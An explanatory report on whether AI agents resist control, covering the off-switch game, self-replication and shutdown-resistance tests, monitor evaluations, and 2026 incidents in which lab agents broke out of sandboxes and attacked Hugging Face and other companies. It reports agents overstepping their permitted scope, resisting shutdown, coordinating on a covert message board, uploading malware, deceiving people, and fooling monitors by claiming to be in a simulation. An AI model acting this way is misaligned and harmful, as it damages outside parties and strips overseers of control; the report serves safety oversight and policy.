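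### Whether trained models pursue reward

The most important objection is that training an agent with reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this case, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and that these need not involve any thought of reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains an agent to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. The training strengthens the agent's tendency to notice and pick up rubbish. If the agent later works out that the button changes how it behaves, it could press the button itself, but that would train it to press the button more and tidy less. An agent whose goal is tidying therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner also points to evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making that their main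 aim.

Cohen answered this objection in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He argued that an agent that has to succeed at many unfamiliar video games must learn during each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to.

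Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can be shaped only by lives people have actually lived. For example, it has had little time to adapt human behaviour to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can prepare an agent for situations that have never occurred.

Neither side has shown what training must produce. Turner's essay mainly concerns a family of training methods in which the agent has no explicit model of the world, according to a note added in 2023, while Cohen's argument concerns agents more advanced than those of the time. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that, as training continued, an OpenAI model became more responsive to what it believed its grader rewarded. This gives Cohen's argument some support, although trying to please a grader is still far from trying to seize control of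 it.

Even if Turner is right, there is still a case for a ban. Cohen and colleagues say that long-term planners in general have an incentive to thwart human control. An agent whose only goal is tidying, for example, can't tidy after people switch it off. Turner's essay includes a similar remark from Quintin Pope, who suggests that the agent would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. The dispute over reward is therefore more about why an agent might resist people than about whether it would.

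### When an agent has a reason to accept shutdown

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent that would not disable its off switch. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human. The human knows whether a particular action would help or hurt, but the robot is unsure.

The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, whether the robot or the human does it.

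Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot estimates a 60% chance of +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
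|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 | Act |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 | Act |

In this example, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should wait only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot is to be wrong about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model the human more realistically, as someone who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

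This has an awkward consequence for human oversight. A reviewer who stops paying attention weakens the robot's reason to consult anyone.

Even with a careful human, the robot may have no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes in another way, it may prefer to disable the off switch, learn what the human wants, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information creates further reasons to disable the switch. For example, a robot might know that a backup has failed when its operator doesn't. If it expects the operator to stop an urgent repair by mistake, it can serve the operator better by going ahead without asking.

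A designer could try to solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of its own judgement. But such a robot is not much use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company would therefore have a commercial reason to build more confident agents, which have less reason to defer.

The game's biggest limitation is that it begins with a robot whose goal is already to serve the human. It describes a design worth aiming for but doesn't show how to train such a robot or recognise one. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of objectives can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of the game with private information. The proof applies only to an agent that has those objectives. If Turner is right that reward doesn't directly become an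 agent's goal, developers can't ensure that an agent has them just by rewarding the right behaviour.

The results suggest that regulators ask what an agent does when it is confident and its supervisor is wrong. Showing that the agent stops on request during an easy task would not test the cases where the theory predicts trouble.

### Why the usual controls on human agents weaken

People have long had to control others who act for them, such as employees and lawyers. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal delegates work to an agent who often knows more about the work and may have different interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory, and legal principles about acting on another's behalf, to AI.

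In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has less information than the agent about what it is doing, so it is hard to judge whether the agent is acting properly. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are allowed or when the agent should ask for consent. The agent might also pass some of the work to other agents that the user knows nothing about.

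A principal can offer a human agent a share of the profits, inspect the accounts, and sue or dismiss the agent for misconduct. Kolt argues that each of these methods might be less effective with AI. Money may not change how an AI agent pursues its goal, and it is unclear how a fine or social disapproval could affect its conduct.

AI agents are difficult to monitor because they act quickly and their decisions are hard to interpret. Suppose an agent takes one action a second, or 86,400 a day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action and works for eight hours can review 960 of them, or about 1%. With ten such agents, the person can review only about 0.1% of the actions. The reviewer may not understand even those, because an agent can reach its goal in a way that no person would have considered. Companies can use other AI models as reviewers, but those models are also agents whose reliability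 somebody has to check.

Kolt argues by comparison with human agents and does not measure how well these controls work on AI. The analysis also probably understates the role of incentives. Developers cannot pay a model, but reward during training does shape its behavior. That reward may teach the model to satisfy the grader instead of the user, much as a badly designed bonus can teach an employee to meet a target in ways that hurt customers.

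Kolt proposes that agents should serve society as well as their users, that outsiders should be able to see more of how companies develop and operate agents, and that the law should allocate liability among the people who design, operate and use them. Software is difficult to punish, but a company that expects to pay damages if an agent escapes has a reason to build a better sandbox before the experiment starts. This incentive is much weaker when the potential damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when no identifiable person is running the agent.

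## Laboratory tests of agents' limits and of the monitors that watch them

Theory can describe when an agent might escape control, but people have to test a particular agent to find out what it does. Some tests measure an agent's ability, such as whether it can copy itself to another computer, and others measure its inclination, such as whether it will break a rule to finish a task. If a developer can show that an agent cannot do something harmful, its inclination to do it matters much less.

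### Whether agents can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, splits self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), installing them on new hardware, and keeping the copy running. The institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models could rent cloud servers and take weights from systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up a copy that would last. The institute concluded that none was yet a credible threat, though models were improving rapidly.

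UK AISI tested these abilities separately. A model that fails at individual steps probably can't do the whole task, but success at each step doesn't prove that it can. For example, a model that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time will complete all four about 41% of the time if the steps are independent.

"Self-replication" also covers a wide range of abilities. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, ranks them from copying a file within a folder to spreading across a network. Pan and colleagues' *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports an early test of the whole process. One model replicated itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to a second computer.

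Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agent had to break into a second server, copy a language model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered queries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs that it didn't refuse, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded in none of 85 such runs, but GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in 33%.

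Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring ability, but it greatly changes the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in only 15% of all 82. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so they copied a model from the Qwen family, which anyone can download. One small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In a single demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across four countries, in under three hours and without human help.

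The test's main weakness is that the targets were easy. Each server had one planted flaw and no other defences, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the hardest step on the real internet would probably be finding a vulnerable server with suitable hardware. The researchers also told the agents to replicate, so the test measured ability, not inclination. They cite UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model tried to replicate spontaneously. On the other hand, the test's rates probably understate what the best current models can do, because the newest models tested date from early 2026.

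A model might also reproduce without copying its weights, by teaching a new model from its own outputs. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small language models can replicate and evolve, but that teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for large ones. For now, a company that keeps a large model's weights secure therefore blocks the model's most practical way to reproduce.

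### Whether models comply with shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would let people switch them off mid-task. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

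*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes tests in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking the models in the user's message to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey an explicit instruction not to interfere with the shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite the instruction.

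Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The study used a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model trying to survive would have had reason to keep resisting, so the original resistance looks more like confusion about which instruction took priority.

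This is reassuring about the models' motives but less reassuring about off switches, because someone running an experiment needs the switch to work even when the instructions are badly written. The switch in this study was a script that the models could interfere with, which is a good reason to put a real switch where the agent can't reach it.

Models may also interfere with the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to preserve the other model, though this count doesn't show how often each one did so. The researchers saw models use deception, disable shutdown mechanisms and copy weights.

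### A hacking exercise with no permitted solution

After Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation to measure how often different models would misbehave. It published the results in its September 2026 alignment assessment. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must find a secret piece of text on a target computer. The agent could get the text only by going outside the systems it had permission to attack. An automated auditor simulated the surrounding internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

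Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Another test gave the agent ordinary programming and data work that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

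| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as the company says, but they did worse in the hacking exercise than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs.

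Another scenario imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect a model with the problem, which makes the other models' results more informative.

The biggest weakness of these tests is that they used a fake internet, and the models often described it as fake. In every hacking run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. If a model attacks only what it has correctly identified as fake, the 82% figure greatly overstates the danger. The auditor also tried to provoke the models, which probably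 raised the rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks arise in real use.

A simulation could also understate the danger. A model that is reckless only in simulations may still be dangerous if it can't tell them from reality, and in the incident that prompted the study, Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation. A capable agent might also behave better in a test that it recognises, as Cohen warned. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether a simulation overstates or understates the danger.

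### Changing the evidence in a real record

Anthropic partly avoided this problem by starting from records of the real incidents. In a resampling test, researchers cut the record off at a chosen action, edit what the model sees, and have the model continue from there many times. If they change only one detail, any difference in behaviour is probably due to that detail.

Evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Just before it committed to uploading malicious software to a public site, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. Stronger evidence raised this to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the sandbox at about the same rate, around 45%. When a line stated outright that it had reached a live computer on the public internet, the model didn't upload the software by its original route, but it looked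 for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of continuations.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. It acted against a real company's website in about 69% of continuations from the unedited record. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

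Instructions also lost their effect quickly. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. That is a serious problem for an agent that works for a day or more after reading its instructions.

The resampling also showed that one apparently reassuring event was probably luck. In the real incident, an internal research model stopped attacking a company after recognising its name. When Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when researchers had told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. Giving an agent a way to quit takes little effort, and this result suggests that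 experimenters should do it routinely.

In resampling, the model inherits a record of earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage it to continue. A newer model also inherits actions that a different model took. Opus 5 always declined to take the next step when given Mythos 5's record, but almost never declined when given the internal model's record. A researcher with only one of those records could have concluded that Opus 5 was very safe or very reckless, depending on which record it was.

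### The same models in a production setup

After its July 2026 hacking test, OpenAI created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during that kind of test, and used it to compared its research setup with the production setup its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the production system prompt and "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools, could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

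The effect is large, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the experiments were preliminary. It also attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

A ratio also doesn't show how much risk remains. Among 1,200 agents, a hundredfold fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave about six that compromised infrastructure, while a hundredfold fall from 5% to 0.05% would probably leave one or none.

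The result is still useful to people who review experiments. Unlike the filters that OpenAI left off in July, an instruction to stay within bounds need not hide a model's ability to hack a target it has permission to attack. Researchers who want to leave the instruction out should therefore have to explain why.

### Whether monitors would have caught the incidents

Both companies ran their monitors on records of the incidents to see what the monitors would have caught. OpenAI's main monitor reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, but the company had not been using it on the July evaluations. OpenAI found that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Another model, which reviews actions that need extra permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, according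 to OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of conduct, so the warning of more than a day may be longer than the monitor would have given for an unfamiliar attack. A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it, and a team at OpenAI had already noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a different monitor, which evaluates a whole series of actions together. The company replayed a small set of tasks in which a long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. That judgement seems generous, since one missed command would have ended every process the agent could end on its machine if the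 command had not timed out. The replays also might not reproduce the original misbehaviour, so an uneventful replay doesn't prove that the safeguards worked.

Anthropic tested several safeguards on three of its incidents. Its cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Auto mode checks each action before the agent takes it, and the offline monitor reviews the record afterwards.

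| Record | Cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model described the harm |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

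The classifiers' perfect score is less impressive because they were probably reacting to instructions that described a hacking exercise. They reacted almost immediately and would react the same way to a legitimate exercise, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. Anthropic also reports that its newer monitors, built to detect sandbox escapes, reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them after the incidents.

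The most worrying figure is the offline monitor's flag rate of 1%, or about 19 of the nearly 1,900 actions in the record. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. If the monitor also flags about 1% of harmless actions, 19 flags would give a reviewer no reason to look closer. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

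Always hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem, because the same monitor probably caught the internal model only by reading what that model wrote about the harm. A company could run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, but this would probably produce more false alarms, and tests on records of known attacks don't show how many.

### Using test results to decide

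A reviewer deciding whether to allow an experiment can rely more on a bad test result than on a good one. If an agent does something severely harmful in 82% of simulated runs, the reviewer has good reason to demand a tighter sandbox, even if the real rate would be much lower. A test in which the agent never does so shows only how it behaves under the conditions tested. Anthropic had tested its models before release, but never in a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

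A reassuring result is most convincing when it shows that a model is unable to do something, such as the basic steps of self-replication, despite serious attempts to help it succeed. But this evidence can go out of date within months. After GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its attempts, a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that its success rate was below about 4%. Four months later, its successor completed a third of the attempts it didn't refuse. Approval should therefore cover only the model, instructions, tools and monitors that the researchers have tested, and a change to any of these should require new tests.

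## Reports of experiments that reached outside systems

In 2026, agents in experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against people and companies outside the laboratory, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Laboratory tests can estimate how often an agent would cross a boundary, but these cases also give some idea of how long people take to notice and how they respond to an early warning.

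### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July hacking test was routine work for OpenAI. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and believed it kept the agents off the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that only a few staff used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

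The trouble began two months earlier, during training on ordinary office and research tasks. OpenAI later found that on May 8 it had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet when the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to do it and tried, without success, to get online through the internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the same service asking other agents for it. As more agents found the notes and added their own, the service became an unplanned message board.

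By May 26, agents were using the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board at about that time and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. The training and the tests continued.

On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised OpenAI that it didn't need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and this time the responders found that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI told the software's maker about one of the flaws on July 6 and let the hacking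 tests resume on July 7.

OpenAI let the tests go ahead twice, on June 27 and July 7, after its staff had seen agents breaking the rules of their environment. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although the June responders had identified one. An ethics board or a regulator reviewing the restart would also have lacked this information unless somebody had passed on what the other teams knew.

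By July 8 the agents were online again and had built a new message board. Some of them ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. Deleting the old messages could not undo anything the model had learned from that training.

Between July 10 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful material about their tasks. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a single server to administrator access in several of the company's computing clusters, so a person who checked the records once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

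OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and outside investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. Agents were still working inside OpenAI's own research network, and on July 19 an alert about unusual activity there started another investigation. Staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, told the company and began shutting the evaluation down. OpenAI made its role public on July 21. Agents had first got online eight weeks earlier, and had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers ten days earlier.

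Confirming that the model was no longer running took longer. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but on July 29 the company found one more version and shut it down too.

### Unplanned cooperation among the agents

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched were on the main message board, but those that had been there for a while usually went along with the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began,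 more than 90% took part.

The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of finishing their task, so that the others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

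Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs might be impossible to break into through the intended flaw. OpenAI had also let some agents reason far more than its customers can, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

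Most of the agents already had the right answer, because they had worked out how to produce the secret text without hacking anything. But they believed that an automatic grader would read their records and reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. If the agents had known that nobody would check, many could have handed in their answers and stopped. That would have spoiled OpenAI's measurement, but the agents might not have attacked Hugging Face.

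Some agents questioned whether they had permission to attack Hugging Face. One wrote that its instructions covered the test's target, not an outside company, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others stayed out of the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical" and one that posted a message declining to take part. The only approval for the attack came from other agents, which had no authority to give it.

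### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests. It disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

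These tests were part of the checks that Anthropic regularly runs before it releases a model. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the agents had no internet access, and the agents' instructions said so, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents didn't need to defeat a barrier to get out.

Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the seven runs. It had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead, gaining access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and kept going.

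Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site from which programmers install packages. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then entered that company's database. Early in the run, it had written that such an upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

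An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. Anthropic's reruns suggest that it stopped mostly by luck. In the remaining incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to end its task.

Nobody monitored the runs in real time, though each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have left an observer plenty of time to step in. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the open connection sooner.

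Anthropic missed the January incident at first. Its July search covered about 141,000 runs and relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a batch of records. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

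The wider search found the cases Anthropic already knew about, which is some evidence that it works. But it relied on Claude to recognise bad behaviour by Claude, and Mythos 5's reasoning could have misled the reviewing model as it misled the offline monitor.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had been told they were offline and "arguably reasonably" took what they found to be part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. For example, when researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic wrote that it should not have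 made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

A closed connection would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic still thinks so. But fixing the connection is not enough, because a model that explains away signs of danger will be a problem again the next time somebody makes a mistake with the environment.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave its agents internet access on purpose and turned off some of their safety filters. The agents had to solve a fictional hacking challenge. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

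AISI ran the evaluation 122 times across several models. Cyber Daily reported that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, which leaves one such run among the other 79. The worst case was the attempt to use invented identities to get malicious code into a public software project.

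AISI noticed much sooner than either company. The activity took place between July 25 and July 28, and AISI started investigating within an hour of spotting it on July 28. It ended the tests, sealed off the environments, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and published an account on August 4. The attempts had failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Even so, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had expected. AISI no longer includes internet access as a standard part of its hacking tests.

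Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What approval would have had to check

Each of these experiments had permission from the organisation that ran it, but not from the people and companies it affected.

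| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | Failed isolation: agents got past the barriers | Misconfiguration: the connection was open by mistake | Deliberate access |
| Who approved the experiment | OpenAI | Anthropic, using tests built by Irregular | AISI |
| What the organisers assumed | The sandbox would keep agents offline | Agents had no internet access | Agents would stay within the exercise while online |
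| Scale | About 700 agents in the attack | Seven runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI, during the tests |
| Delay | About nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to the link with OpenAI | Up to about three months for the first three incidents; about seven for the other | Three days at most |
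| Who heard first from the organisers | Hugging Face, July 20 | Irregular and the affected organisations, July 27 | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Organiser's first public account | July 21 | July 30; the January incident on September 9 | August 4 |

An outside authority with the power to refuse permission would probably have helped most in Anthropic's case. An inspector who asked for proof that the test machines were offline would have had a good chance of finding the open connection, even without understanding the model. Anthropic lists checking every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

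The same inspection might well have passed OpenAI's sandbox in early May, because OpenAI had validated it and nobody yet knew about the flaws that the agents later used to get through it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes pessimistically that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment. But by July 7 an inspector could have asked what agents had already done in the sandbox, a much better question than whether it was sound. A permit would have been useful at that point only if OpenAI had to report such events and the authority could suspend the work.

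A licence would also have had to cover training, because one for hacking tests alone would not have applied to the spreadsheet task in May, where the behaviour started. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the training runs behind the research model went on, and that some of this probing had earned them reward.

A reviewer of AISI's test would have had to weigh a risk that the organisers had knowingly accepted. Internet access makes a test more realistic, and it was probably why the institute saw this behaviour. A reviewer could have allowed the access and still required written limits and live monitoring. The three-day delay suggests that fairly close attention is possible, though it was long enough for an agent to approach a real person under a false name.

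### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Journalists disagreed about whether to call the agents' behavior "rogue". In their headlines, Scientific American described agents as going "rogue again", while Techdirt wrote that they were not going "rogue".

The word fits the OpenAI case fairly well if it means that agents knowingly exceeded what people had allowed. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical before joining it. OpenAI itself refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed".

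The description fits less well if it means that the agents had aims of their own, because they were trying to pass a test that people had given them. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the agents had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Some agents in the OpenAI case came closest to having an independent aim when they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group, but they were mostly trying to help other agents pass.

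Critics of the word also worry that it lets the organisers off. People instructed these agents to hack, removed the filters, supplied tasks that had no solution and, in AISI's case, opened the connection to the internet. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an admission of fault second. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained of the opposite error, that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

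An agent can do what its makers trained it to do and still be out of their control. For about nine days, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody there could have decided to stop it or repair its effects, whatever the agents' motives were.

### How much outsiders could check

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the organisations that caused them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)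 reported that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26 and that the outside investigators released 91 pages the same day.

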